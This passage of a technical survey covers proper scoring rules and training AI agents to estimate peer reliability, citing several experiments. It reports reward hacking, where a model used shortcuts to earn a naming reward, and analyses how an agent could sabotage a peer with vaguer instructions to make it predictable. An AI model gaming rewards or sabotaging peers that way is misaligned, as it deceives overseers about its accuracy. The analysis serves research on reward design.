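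For the Brier score as a reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At q = 0.7, the curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4, so its tangent reaches −0.09 = −(0.3²) at p = 1 and −0.49 = −(0.7²) at p = 0. An agent that believes 0.7 but states 0.9 gets the tangent at 0.9, which has height −0.25 at p = 0.7, lower than the −0.21 it would get by stating 0.7.

Absolute error fails this test. An honest agent with belief p expects a reward of −2p(1 − p), which is convex, but the rewards do not lie on its tangents. At 0.7 the curve has slope 0.8, while the line through the two possible rewards for stating 0.7 has slope 0.4, so the line lies above the curve for beliefs just below 0.7. An agent that believes 0.6 therefore has a smaller expected loss if it states 0.7 (0.46) than if it states 0.6 (0.48).

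### What the Brier score measures

The average Brier score over many questions combines calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of the questions:

average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

Computing these terms requires grouping the questions by the agent's stated estimate. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's estimate and its success rate, averaged over questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, averaged the same way. Outcome uncertainty is the overall success rate multiplied by the overall failure rate. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of this decomposition for every proper rule.

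The agents X, Y and Z from the first section each judged the same ten answers, six of which were right.

| Agent | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (always 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Y (0.8 for algebra, 0.4 for geometry) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 |
| Z (0.9 if right, 0.7 if wrong) | 0.202 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.202 |

X always states the average success rate, so it has no calibration error, but it has the worst score because its discrimination is zero. A reward for calibration alone would be the same for X and Y. Y and Z have almost the same score, but relabelling would reduce Z's loss to zero and leave Y's unchanged. A designer should therefore look at the separate terms as well as the total.

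*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses a similar example to argue against expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed success rate across confidence bins. Suppose half of all tasks succeed with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. An agent that states the right probability for each task has an ECE of zero, but so does an agent that always states 0.5. Their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.25, respectively.

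Discrimination also determines how much an agent gains by looking for evidence. Y's advantage over X is 0.04 per question, so if reading the question closely enough to recognise its topic carried a penalty of 0.05, X's behaviour would earn more. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies which bounded rule gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to gather information. For a yes-or-no event, one optimal rule gives the same score to every report above the prior probability, and likewise to every report below it. Such a rule is not strictly proper, so the strongest incentive to look for evidence can conflict with learning exact probabilities.

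Outcome uncertainty depends on the peer rather than on the agent judging it. Even a perfect estimate has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 for a peer with reliability 0.5, but only 0.0475 for one with reliability 0.95. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between agents that judged different peers. Meteorologists adjust for this with a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the average success rate. By this measure, Y's loss is one sixth lower than X's. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts. Skill scores are therefore better suited to describing results than to training.

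### How strictly proper rules differ

The same estimate minimises expected loss under every strictly proper rule, but the rules penalise mistakes differently. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, two rules can rank imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data. Suppose A's reliability is 0.9, and one agent estimates it at 0.8 while another estimates it at 0.99. The overconfident agent has a slightly lower expected Brier loss than the cautious one (0.098 against 0.100) but a much higher expected log loss (0.47 against 0.36).

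The log score has no limit on its penalty. If A fails after the agent stated 0.99, the log loss is 4.6. At 0.9999 it is 9.2, and at 1 it is infinite. The Brier loss for the same three statements rises only from 0.98 to 1. Under the log score, a single wrong label can therefore dominate the average loss, and a large penalty can outweigh a task reward added to it. A designer can limit estimates to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99. This keeps the log loss below 4.7, and an agent whose belief is inside the range still does best by stating it.

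The log score's severity is useful when rare failures matter. If a peer fails once in 1,000 tasks and the agent states that it fails once in 100, the error adds 0.00008 to the expected Brier loss and 0.0067, about 80 times as much, to the expected log loss. The two penalties differ much less near one half, where stating 0.6 for a peer with reliability 0.5 adds 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.02 under the log score.

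A result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery review, explains these differences in terms of decisions. If using a wrong answer from A carries a loss of c and rejecting a right one carries a loss of 1 − c, the agent should use A's answer unchecked exactly when A's probability of being right is above the threshold c.

An agent that faces one such decision at every threshold c from 0 to 1 uses the answer at thresholds below its estimate q and rejects it at thresholds above q. If A is right, the agent loses 1 − c at each threshold above q, for a total of (1 − q)²/2. If A is wrong, it loses c at each threshold below q, for a total of q²/2. These totals are half the Brier score, so the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold. Other proper rules give different weights, equal to the curvature of G.

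| Rule | Largest loss | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.8 | Weight at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | unlimited | 4 | 6.25 | 101 |
| Spherical | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

In the first section's example, a perfect check carried a penalty of 1. If an error carries a penalty of 5, the agent should use A's answer unchecked when its estimate is above 0.8. If an error carries a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99. The log score gives much more weight to the 0.99 threshold than to the 0.8 threshold, while the spherical score emphasises decisions near one half.

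A designer who knows which thresholds matter can choose the weights directly. Raghu and colleagues use a family of rules in which the weight at threshold c is c^(α−1)·(1 − c)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and letting both approach 0 gives the log score. With α = 5 and β = 2, the weight is greatest at 0.8. Every rule in the family with α and β above 0 is strictly proper and bounded. Putting all the weight on one threshold, as the zero-one score does at one half, would train the agent only to state whether A's reliability is above or below that threshold.

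When the thresholds are unknown or varied, the Brier score is a sensible default because it is bounded and weights all thresholds equally. The log score is better when the agent must distinguish reliable peers from extremely reliable ones and the labels are accurate enough.

### Scoring estimates that change at every turn

A peer may work on a task for many turns, and the agent can revise its estimate after each one. Raghu and colleagues score the whole sequence. If q_t is the estimate after turn t, y is the final outcome and w_t is a positive weight chosen in advance, the score is

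w₁·S(q₁, y) + w₂·S(q₂, y) + … + w_T·S(q_T, y)

If S is strictly proper, the agent gets the best expected total only by stating, at every turn, the probability of eventual success given what it has seen so far. The proof applies the one-estimate result at each turn and adds up the losses. The estimates can rise and fall, as they should when a peer makes a mistake and then repairs it. A designer can use the weights to emphasise early turns, when there is still time to change course.

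Simpler methods score a single number computed from the sequence of estimates. Scoring only the last estimate leaves the agent free to state anything earlier. Scoring the average can reward exaggeration over honesty. Suppose the probability of success is 0.5 after the first turn, then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. An honest agent's averages are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the current probability, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier loss. An agent that states 0.5 and then exaggerates to 0.9 or 0.1 gets averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and avoids the extra loss.

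Scoring the lowest estimate has a similar problem. When the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, an honest agent's lowest estimate is still 0.5. An agent that stated 1 on the first turn and 0.7 on the second would have a lowest estimate of 0.7, which is correct, so it gains by starting with an estimate it doesn't believe.

Another option is to reward each revision by how much it improves the score. Robin Hanson's market scoring rules, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, do this for a series of forecasters, each revising the previous forecast. This works less well for one agent that revises its own estimates, because its rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. The intermediate estimates cancel out, so the agent again has a reason to be honest only at the end.

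Some runs reach a limit on the number of turns before the outcome is known. If the designer can estimate the probability of success from that point, for instance by continuing the run many times, they can average the agent's scores for success and failure, weighted by that probability. Counting every unfinished run as a failure changes the event the agent is predicting to "A finishes within the limit and succeeds".

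Raghu and colleagues used these scores to evaluate, but not train, a single model, Gemma 4 31B, which estimated its own chance of success rather than a peer's. On 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the model mostly stated confidences between 0.90 and 1. Rescaling them improved the average log score by 5.67, nearly all of it by removing overconfidence. Discrimination barely changed, and the rescaled estimates were only 0.008 better than always stating the average success rate, so they were still of very little use for predicting which runs would succeed.

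On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 runs in the analysis reached the limit. These runs were three times as long as the others on average, but the model's confidence in them was almost the same. Dropping them would probably have removed the harder tasks. Counting them as failures raised the average log score from −0.816 to −0.657, but this is weak evidence of better forecasting because their true outcomes were unknown.

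### An experiment with human forecasters

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, tested whether the choice of scoring rule changes the beliefs people report about others' behaviour. In their experiment, 48 students at Princeton first played a two-player game in which each player repeatedly chose green or red. The students then watched replays of seven pairs from an earlier experiment. After seeing a pair's first five rounds, they forecast one player's choice in each of the next five, so each student made 35 forecasts.

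Palfrey and Wang paid a third of the students under each of three rules: the Brier score, the log score, and a linear score equal to the probability given to the actual choice. The linear score is 1 minus the absolute error, so it is improper. Because the log score's penalty can be infinite, they limited all forecasts to between 10% and 90%.

| Rule | Average distance from 50% | Forecasts of exactly 10% or 90% | Calibration slope |
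|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% | −0.17 |
| Brier | 16.4 points | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Log | 10.2 points | 2.5% | 0.31 |

The calibration slope measures how much the actual frequency of green rose with the forecast. It is 1 for perfect calibration and 0 for forecasts with no information. The linear score, which is improper, produced the most extreme forecasts, as the theory predicts. These forecasts were worse than uninformative, since players chose green 37% of the time when students gave it a 90% chance and 53% of the time when students gave it a 10% chance.

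The proper rules did better, but a slope of 0.3 is far from calibrated. The two proper rules also produced clearly different forecasts, although in theory both reward the same honest answer. Palfrey and Wang could not fully explain this difference. The students also did not completely follow the incentives of the linear score. Anyone with a belief other than 50% should have stated 10% or 90%, but only a third of forecasts were at those values.

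Unlike most work on language models, this is direct evidence about forecasts of other agents. But the forecasters were people responding to payments, not models in training, and the players' choices were close to coin flips, which left little to predict. The evidence still suggests that a strictly proper rule gives the right incentive without guaranteeing that a forecaster reaches the best estimate.

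### When honesty is the best strategy

The result that honesty earns the most under a strictly proper rule depends on three assumptions.

**Scoring rules such as the Brier score assume that the forecaster maximises its expected score.** Liu and Saona give an example in which an analyst is paid 100 × (1 − Brier score) and believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. Stating 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while stating 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75. Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected reward, so this problem should not arise unless the designer transforms the reward. If the reward were the square root of a payment like the analyst's, for example, stating its belief would no longer be the agent's best choice.

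A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honest estimates only if the forecaster has no other stake in what it states. Suppose the agent receives the negative Brier score plus a bonus of 0.2 times its estimate, perhaps because a judge prefers confident reports. Its expected reward is then greatest when its estimate is 0.1 above the peer's reliability, so it will state 0.8 for a peer with reliability 0.7. Palfrey and Wang compared their students with the original players, who had forecast their opponents' choices while also earning money from the game. The correlation between forecasts and choices was 0.02 for the players, compared with 0.14 for students under the Brier score and 0.09 for students under the log score. The players' stake in the game may have contributed to this difference, but the two groups also came from different universities and had different instructions.

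A proper scoring rule may fail to reward honesty when the forecast affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the statement with the best expected score can then differ from what the forecaster believes once it has made that statement.

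## Restricting the evidence the estimate may use

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards the best estimate an agent can make from the evidence it has, which may include evidence the designer wanted it to ignore. Suppose an agent is meant to judge peer A from A's past answers but can also see A's answer to a new question. If the new answer is obviously right, the agent can give it a high probability of being correct without reading the past answers. The agent then doesn't learn to judge A from past answers, which it would need to do when it cannot check the new answer.

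Zhou and colleagues designed Epistemic Context Learning to prevent this by hiding the new question and answers while the agent judges its peers. It appears to be the closest experiment so far to rewarding trust estimates about peers during reinforcement learning, although the agent earns its reward by naming the most reliable peer and never has to give a probability.

### The setting

The agent reads a record of five earlier questions with every peer's answers, then a new question with the peers' answers to it. The record does not mark the earlier answers as right or wrong, so the agent has to judge them itself.

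Even an agent that judges single answers poorly can learn from such a record. Suppose one of two peers is always right and the other always wrong, and the agent can tell which answer is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it trusts the peer it favoured on most of the five questions, it will trust the reliable peer 84% of the time.

The controlled tests used two peers of this kind. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train small language models on mathematics problems from Math500 and programming problems from LiveCode. In one version the agent saw only the peers' final answers to the new question, and in another it also saw their reasoning. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, when it saw only final answers.

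### What training on final answers produced

Training on the task reward alone raised accuracy from 67.6% to 73.0% on Math500 and from 50.0% to 75.7% on LiveCode. Always copying the reliable peer would have given 100%.

The Flip test checks whether a model uses the record. At test time, the peer with the perfect record gives a wrong answer to the new question, and the peer that was always wrong gives the right one. Suppose the model follows the peer with the better record on a share h of questions and ignores the record on the rest, where its accuracy is a. Its normal accuracy is h + (1 − h)a and its Flip accuracy is (1 − h)a, so the difference is h.

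In the Flip test, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 and from 75.7% to 67.6% on LiveCode. By this rough calculation, the model's answers depended on the record only about 11% of the time on Math500 and 8% on LiveCode. When the model could also see the peers' reasoning, accuracy fell by 5.4 points on Math500 and rose by 2.7 points on LiveCode. Training had mostly taught the model to compare the new answers with each other.

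In the All-Wrong test, both peers answer the new question incorrectly. Accuracy fell to 5.4% on Math500 and 12.2% on LiveCode, although the same model trained without peers scored 64.9% and 63.5%. The model adopted its peers' mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues call conformity. The training data encouraged conformity because one peer was always right, so an answer that neither peer gave was never correct.

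Conformity may also depend on a model's size. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) used GRPO in a setting where all the peers could be wrong at once. They measured how much a model's accuracy changed when it saw its peers' answers. Training with peers present worsened this change by about 4% for 3-billion-parameter models and improved it by about 4% for larger ones. However, their record showed how often each peer had agreed with the model, not how often the peer had been right.

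### Rewarding the agent for naming the reliable peer

To make the model use the record, Zhou and colleagues added a reward of 1 for naming the reliable peer and 0 for naming the other. Adding this reward to the original training lowered the model's accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 and from 75.7% to 55.4% on LiveCode.

They attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the model used shortcuts in the new round to earn the naming reward. During training, the reliable peer's new answer was always right, so the model could name whichever peer's new answer looked better without reading the record.

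This explains why the model might not learn to use the record, but not why its answers were worse than without the naming reward. The two rewards may have interfered with each other. If they had equal weight, a response that named the right peer but answered the question wrongly would receive the same reward as one that named the wrong peer but answered correctly. For this model, Zhou and colleagues report only the final accuracy. A Flip test would have helped check their explanation.

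### Hiding the new answers

Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two stages, here called the record stage and the answer stage.

1. In the record stage, the model sees only the record. It writes an analysis and names the peer it considers most trustworthy.
2. In the answer stage, the model sees what it concluded in the record stage, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer sees the record. It then gives its final answer.

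The naming reward applies only to the record stage and the task reward only to the answer stage. The model hasn't seen the new answers during the record stage, so it can't use them to earn the naming reward. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that used the task reward for both stages.

| Training of Qwen 2.5-3B | Math500, answers only | LiveCode, answers only | Math500, with reasoning | LiveCode, with reasoning |
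|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, task reward | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| One stage, task and naming rewards | 62.2% | 55.4% | 75.7% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, task reward only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, task and naming rewards | 81.1% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The naming reward reduced accuracy in every one-stage comparison and raised it in every two-stage comparison. This is good evidence that the effect of rewarding an agent for judging its peers depends on what the agent can see when it judges them. Even without training, separating the stages raised accuracy on LiveCode from 50.0% to 75.7%, as much as one-stage training did.

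The test sets were small, however. The percentages are consistent with 37 questions for Math500 and 74 for LiveCode. If those counts are right, the Math500 gain from 73.0% to 81.1% is a difference of three questions, and the LiveCode gain is a difference of ten, which is less likely to be chance.

### Harder questions and more peers

Zhou and colleagues then used four peers and two harder question sets, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In the "natural" setting, the strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash and the other three were much weaker models. In the "adversarial" setting, one model played all four peers, arguing for the right answer as one peer and for wrong answers as the other three.

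They trained two models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, with and without the naming reward. The reward raised accuracy in nine of the 16 comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. For example, it raised Qwen 3-4B's accuracy on natural GPQA from 62.5% to 70.0% when the model saw only final answers, but lowered it from 82.5% to 77.5% when the model also saw reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models that already summarise their peers well may lose something when they have to reduce the summary to one name. Chance could also explain many of these differences, because the test sets had only 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 40 questions is about 7 percentage points.

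In the adversarial setting, the trained Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 97% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 53% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. This is probably because the record didn't show which earlier answers were right, and the model often couldn't tell on GPQA. If the designer had marked the answers, the model could have identified the reliable peer from a single earlier question, since the other three peers were always wrong.

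Naming the right peer improved the model's answers. On GPQA, Qwen 3-8B answered 75% of questions correctly after naming the right peer and 33% after naming a wrong one. The difficulty of the new question can't explain this gap, because the questions in the record were random and the model named a peer before seeing the new question. However, one group had only 16 questions and the other had 24.

The two-stage models also depended more visibly on the record. In the Flip test on adversarial MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 63.3% for the trained Qwen 3-4B and from 97.8% to 66.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had no extra training. These drops confirm that the models used the record, but they also show how much a previously reliable peer could lower accuracy if it started giving wrong answers.

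An outdated record may do less damage if the agent keeps getting feedback. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave useful evidence to two of six agents and let a selection algorithm learn over 40 questions whom to consult. For the next 40 questions, they left the evidence where it was or moved it to two other agents. The benefit of keeping the old record over starting afresh was 1.4 points smaller when the evidence moved. The 95% interval ran from 3.5 points smaller to 0.7 points larger, so the experiment did not establish any harm.

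Epistemic Context Learning did not stop models from conforming to their peers. Zhou and colleagues ran the All-Wrong test on three larger models without extra training, using the adversarial GPQA questions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the two-stage method did worse than showing the model its peers' new answers with no record. With final answers only, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 72.5% without the record and 35.0% when it first had to name a trustworthy peer. The latter rose to 55.0% when the model was also given its own independent answer.

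### What the experiment does not measure

These experiments show that a model can learn to recognise a reliable peer, but they do not test calibration. The model never states a probability, and a reward of 1 or 0 for naming the best peer can't train it to state one (see the previous section).

The controlled and adversarial tests also make recognition unusually easy, because every peer is either always right or always wrong. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the record from five questions to two, Qwen 3-4B's accuracy on adversarial MMLU-Pro, with reasoning visible, fell only from 90.0% to 87.8%. Less extreme peers are much harder to tell apart. If peer A is right 75% of the time and peer B is right 50% of the time, then even with every past answer correctly marked, A has only a 70% chance of being ahead after five questions. There is an 18% chance that they are tied and a 12% chance that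 B is ahead.

The natural setting is more realistic because the strong peer, Gemini 3 Flash, makes mistakes. On its own, it scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro and 90.0% on GPQA. But the naming reward still depended on which peer the designer had chosen as the strong one, rather than on whether that peer's new answer was correct. An agent could be certain which peer was Gemini 3 Flash and still be justified in giving its next GPQA answer only a 90% chance of being correct.

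### The cost of hiding the new answer

Seeing a peer's new answer can help an agent judge whether the peer is right. Suppose that, based on peer A's record, its new answer has a 0.75 chance of being right. The agent then checks the answer with a test that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the test accepts the answer, the probability rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.075) = 0.89. If it rejects the answer, the probability falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.175) = 0.46. Using the test reduces the expected Brier loss from 0.188 to 0.147, but the agent can't use it without seeing the answer.

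*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) provides the best evidence on this drawback. Its system keeps a memory of each peer's graded results on different kinds of task and uses it to choose among three peers. The paper compares two methods of choosing on 2,685 questions in mathematics, question answering and programming. One used only the memory and the new question, while the other also had a language model judge the peers' new answers. The peers' overall accuracies were between 47% and 56%, so the test was much less artificial than one with perfect and useless peers.

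They also made the peers' records change by swapping two peers' answers on some questions where the usually best peer was right and the other was wrong. The table shows how often the system chose a right answer with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge.

| Share of eligible questions exchanged | New answers only | Memory and question | Memory, question and new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 77.4% | 71.8% |
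| 50% | 68.9% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| 90% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 77.0% |

Hiding the new answers from the judge did little harm when the record was consistent. With no answers exchanged, hiding them raised accuracy for four of the five judges tested. When half the eligible answers were exchanged, the record no longer clearly favoured one peer, and hiding the new answers lowered accuracy for four of the five. The quality of the judge also mattered. When the judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and 90% of eligible answers were exchanged, accuracy was 76.9% with the new answers hidden and 71.1% with them shown.

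The record stage of Epistemic Context Learning also hides the new question. This is probably unnecessary, because the question doesn't reveal which peer answered it correctly, and it helps the agent decide which parts of the record are relevant. Feng and colleagues tested a Beta count that kept one score for each peer and ignored the question. With no exchanges, it was right 51.4% of the time, at least 13 points below choosing based on both the memory and the question. Always choosing the best peer would have scored 55.7%, so part of that gap may come from how quickly the count discounted old results.

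### Asking for a probability

A designer could adapt the two-stage method to train numeric trust estimates without losing the evidence in the new answers:

1. Show the agent the record and the new question, and ask for the probability that each peer will answer correctly.
2. Reveal the peers' answers and ask for revised probabilities.
3. Ask the agent for its own final answer.
4. Score both sets of probabilities with a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, against whether each peer's new answer was right.

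The agent writes its first estimates before it sees the new answers, so those estimates cannot depend on them. The revised estimates can use all the evidence. Each score should apply only to the text that produced it, as in Epistemic Context Learning. The training data would also need peers of intermediate reliability. If every peer were always right or always wrong, the best-scoring estimates would be close to 0 or 1, and the agent would get little practice stating values in between.

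The agent could state the probabilities in words or produce them through a separate numeric output. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a numeric output and passes it to another agent, though it trains an agent's confidence in its own answers rather than its trust in peers.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) offers a simple prompt format for the answer stage. The prompt lists each peer's answer with a reliability score to two decimal places, and instructs the model to prefer higher scores but keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct. This format might reduce the conformity in the All-Wrong test, because a score of 0.55 gives the model more reason to check a peer's answer than a statement that the peer is the most trustworthy. Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

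## Training the estimate with a separate prediction loss

The designer can add an output to the agent's neural network that predicts whether peer A will succeed, so the agent doesn't have to write its trust estimate in words. This output is trained to reduce its prediction error, called an auxiliary loss, while reinforcement learning trains the agent's behaviour as usual. Researchers have trained game-playing and language-model agents this way to predict other agents' actions, movements and hidden roles. None of the experiments below directly trains an estimate of one peer's reliability, so they provide evidence about the method but not about its use for estimating trust.

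### How the loss trains the network

Suppose the network has condensed everything the agent has seen into a list of numbers, h. The policy reads h to choose an action. The extra output, usually called a head, reads the same h and computes

q = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are the head's own parameters and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Once A's label y arrives, the training program computes the loss. For a yes-or-no label this is usually cross-entropy, another name for the log loss.

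The slope of this loss with respect to w·h + b is q − y. If the head gives A a 0.75 chance of success and A fails, the slope is 0.75 and gradient descent lowers the estimate. If A succeeds, the slope is −0.25 and the estimate rises by a third as much. These changes balance when A succeeds 75% of the time, which is when the estimate is correct.

The gradient also continues through the head into the layers that computed h. The network therefore minimises a combined loss,

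L = L_RL + λ·L_pred

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_pred is the prediction loss and λ sets its weight. The shared layers learn to keep information about A even when it rarely affects the task reward. In a long task, the reward may arrive only at the end, while labels can train the shared layers at every turn.

### The two parts of the gradient

An auxiliary loss also gives the agent less incentive to influence its peers than a reward for accurate prediction would. Suppose the agent writes the instructions that A follows. The network's parameters θ then affect the expected score through the estimate q and through A's reliability r, which depends on the instructions. Differentiating the expected score gives

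[r·S′(q, 1) + (1 − r)·S′(q, 0)]·dq/dθ + [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]·dr/dθ

where S′ is the slope of the score with respect to q. For the negative Brier score, this becomes

2(r − q)·dq/dθ + (2q − 1)·dr/dθ

The dq/dθ term is the forecasting part, which moves the estimate towards A's reliability. The dr/dθ term is the influence part, which moves A's reliability in whichever direction improves the score.

If q and r are both 0.4, the forecasting part is zero because the estimate is already right. The influence part is −0.2·dr/dθ, so the agent can still improve its score by making A less reliable. If the agent writes vaguer instructions and A's reliability falls to 0.1, the expected Brier loss falls from 0.24 to 0.18, and then to 0.09 once the estimate also falls to 0.1. If A's reliability were above one half, the influence part would instead reward the agent for helping A, which also makes A more predictable.

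An auxiliary loss keeps only the forecasting part. A has already finished when the training program computes the loss, and the program differentiates S(q, y) with y held constant, so the gradient does not include the effect of the instructions on y. A policy gradient method that uses the score as a reward also includes the influence part, because it reinforces everything the agent did before a high score, including writing vague instructions.

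Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* makes the same distinction for an AI whose predictions influence events. Under some conditions, differentiating the score for an outcome that has already happened leads to a prediction that is accurate once the AI has made it. Differentiating the expected score leads instead towards the prediction with the best score, which Oesterheld and colleagues proved may not be accurate. A stop-gradient is a programming instruction that passes a value forward but blocks the gradient from flowing back through it. In an auxiliary loss, the label behaves as if it were behind a stop-gradient.

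### How influence can return

The prediction loss can still change how the agent treats A, because the policy uses layers that the loss trains. An update that improves the estimate may also make the instructions vaguer or clearer. This is a side effect, and the loss does not favour changes that make A predictable. A designer can prevent this side effect by placing a stop-gradient between the shared layers and the head, but the shared layers would then learn nothing from the labels.

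The policy also generates the data used for the prediction loss. If the agent stops giving A hard questions, for instance because it earns more task reward by answering them itself, the remaining labels come from easy questions and the prediction loss falls. The agent then appears to have become better at judging A, although its estimates for hard questions may be as bad as before.

Selection can make such accidents increasingly common. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a learner that repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both with an average of zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the current prediction worse but made the other number easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

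They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the bad prediction to get easier ones later, although the loss function was unchanged. Rotating learners among copies of the environment meant that one learner's influence benefited another, and this reduced the behaviour to nearly its original level. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

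A designer who trains twenty agents and keeps the one with the lowest prediction loss may also be selecting the agent that made its peers most predictable, rather than the one with the best judgement. Comparing the agents on recorded episodes would be safer, because they would all judge the same finished work and none could affect it.

### Early work on predicting other agents

In *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019) added a head that predicted another agent's next action. They tested it in a game where two agents carry an object together and in a small version of Pommerman, where two agents try to catch each other in bomb blasts. In both games, agents with the head earned more reward than agents trained by the same algorithm without it. The other agents followed fixed strategies, so the head never had to predict an agent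 that was also learning.

In Pommerman, the agents with the prediction head learned to trap their opponent in the flames by blocking its moves, which the baseline agents never learned to do. The incentive for this trick came from the task reward, not the prediction loss, but predicting the opponent probably made the trick easier to learn. An auxiliary loss can therefore give an agent knowledge that helps it influence others for another reward, even though the loss itself gives no direct incentive to do so.

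In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Moreno, Hughes and colleagues trained agents to estimate hidden information, including other agents' beliefs. In their main game, two players collect rocks, papers and scissors, and each does best by collecting whatever beats the other's collection. A recurrent network summarised what the agent had seen in a memory updated at every step, and a second model turned this summary into probabilities for what each player had collected. The loss was the negative log of the probability assigned to what they had actually collected.

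These agents had two recurrent networks, one trained by the reinforcement learning loss and the other by the belief loss. The policy took input from both, but Moreno and colleagues found it helpful to use stop-gradients so that each loss trained only its own network. For a trust estimate, this also prevents the task reward from distorting the features the estimate depends on. The agents earned more than agents of the same design whose second network learned only from rewards. Agents that predicted their opponent's actions and observations instead of the collections did poorly.

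Their second game shows why. Player 1 must find out which of two doors hides a tiger, and each round has a 50% chance of a growl that reveals the door. Player 2 hears whether there was a growl but not where it came from. If player 2 learns from single samples of player 1's belief, "left" comes up half the time whether or not the tiger growled, so player 2 can't tell whether player 1 knows the answer. Learning from ten samples at a time solved the problem, because all ten agree after a growl. A label for whether player 1's best guess is right would also solve it, since that guess is always right after a growl but right only half the time after silence in the first round.

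### Predictive auxiliary learning

In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used separate outputs to predict every agent's movements and future rewards. The outputs used the same memory as the policy, and their loss was the mean squared error. The system used them only during training. The table shows the effect of removing them in a football game and in a game where agents search for prey among obstacles.

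| Version | Football, success rate | Search, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 83.6% | 22.2 |
| Movement only | 73.0% | 24.5 |
| Rewards only | 19.1% | 36.9 |
| Neither | 8.4% | 39.4 |

Most of the improvement in performance came from predicting movement. Yet across the two games, performance correlated more strongly with the accuracy of the reward predictions (0.55) than with that of the movement predictions (0.41). Huang and colleagues explain that predicting others' rewards added little because the agent already had a critic, a part of the network that predicts the agent's own reward. A correlation between prediction accuracy and performance therefore doesn't show how much the predictions helped.

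The reward prediction in the football game is close to an estimate of success. Every agent received 1 if the team scored and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, so the expected future reward was the probability that the team would score. The squared error was therefore the Brier score, although nothing kept the output between 0 and 1. The output predicted the success of the whole team, including the agent itself, so it could not have shown which teammate was reliable.

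The movement predictions are harder to interpret as beliefs. When an agent had received no recent messages, it predicted shorter movements for its teammates, which Huang and colleagues interpret as uncertainty. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average, which is no movement both for a teammate equally likely to go left or right and for one certain to stay still. A trust estimate avoids this ambiguity because the average of a 0-or-1 label is the probability that the label is 1.

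### BCMAAC

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) applies the idea to pairs of language models. Its method, BCMAAC, trains two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model that see different parts of a task and have different abilities. In Stateful Tool, a simulated phone assistant, for example, one agent can look up information and the other can change settings and send messages. Each round of training has four steps.

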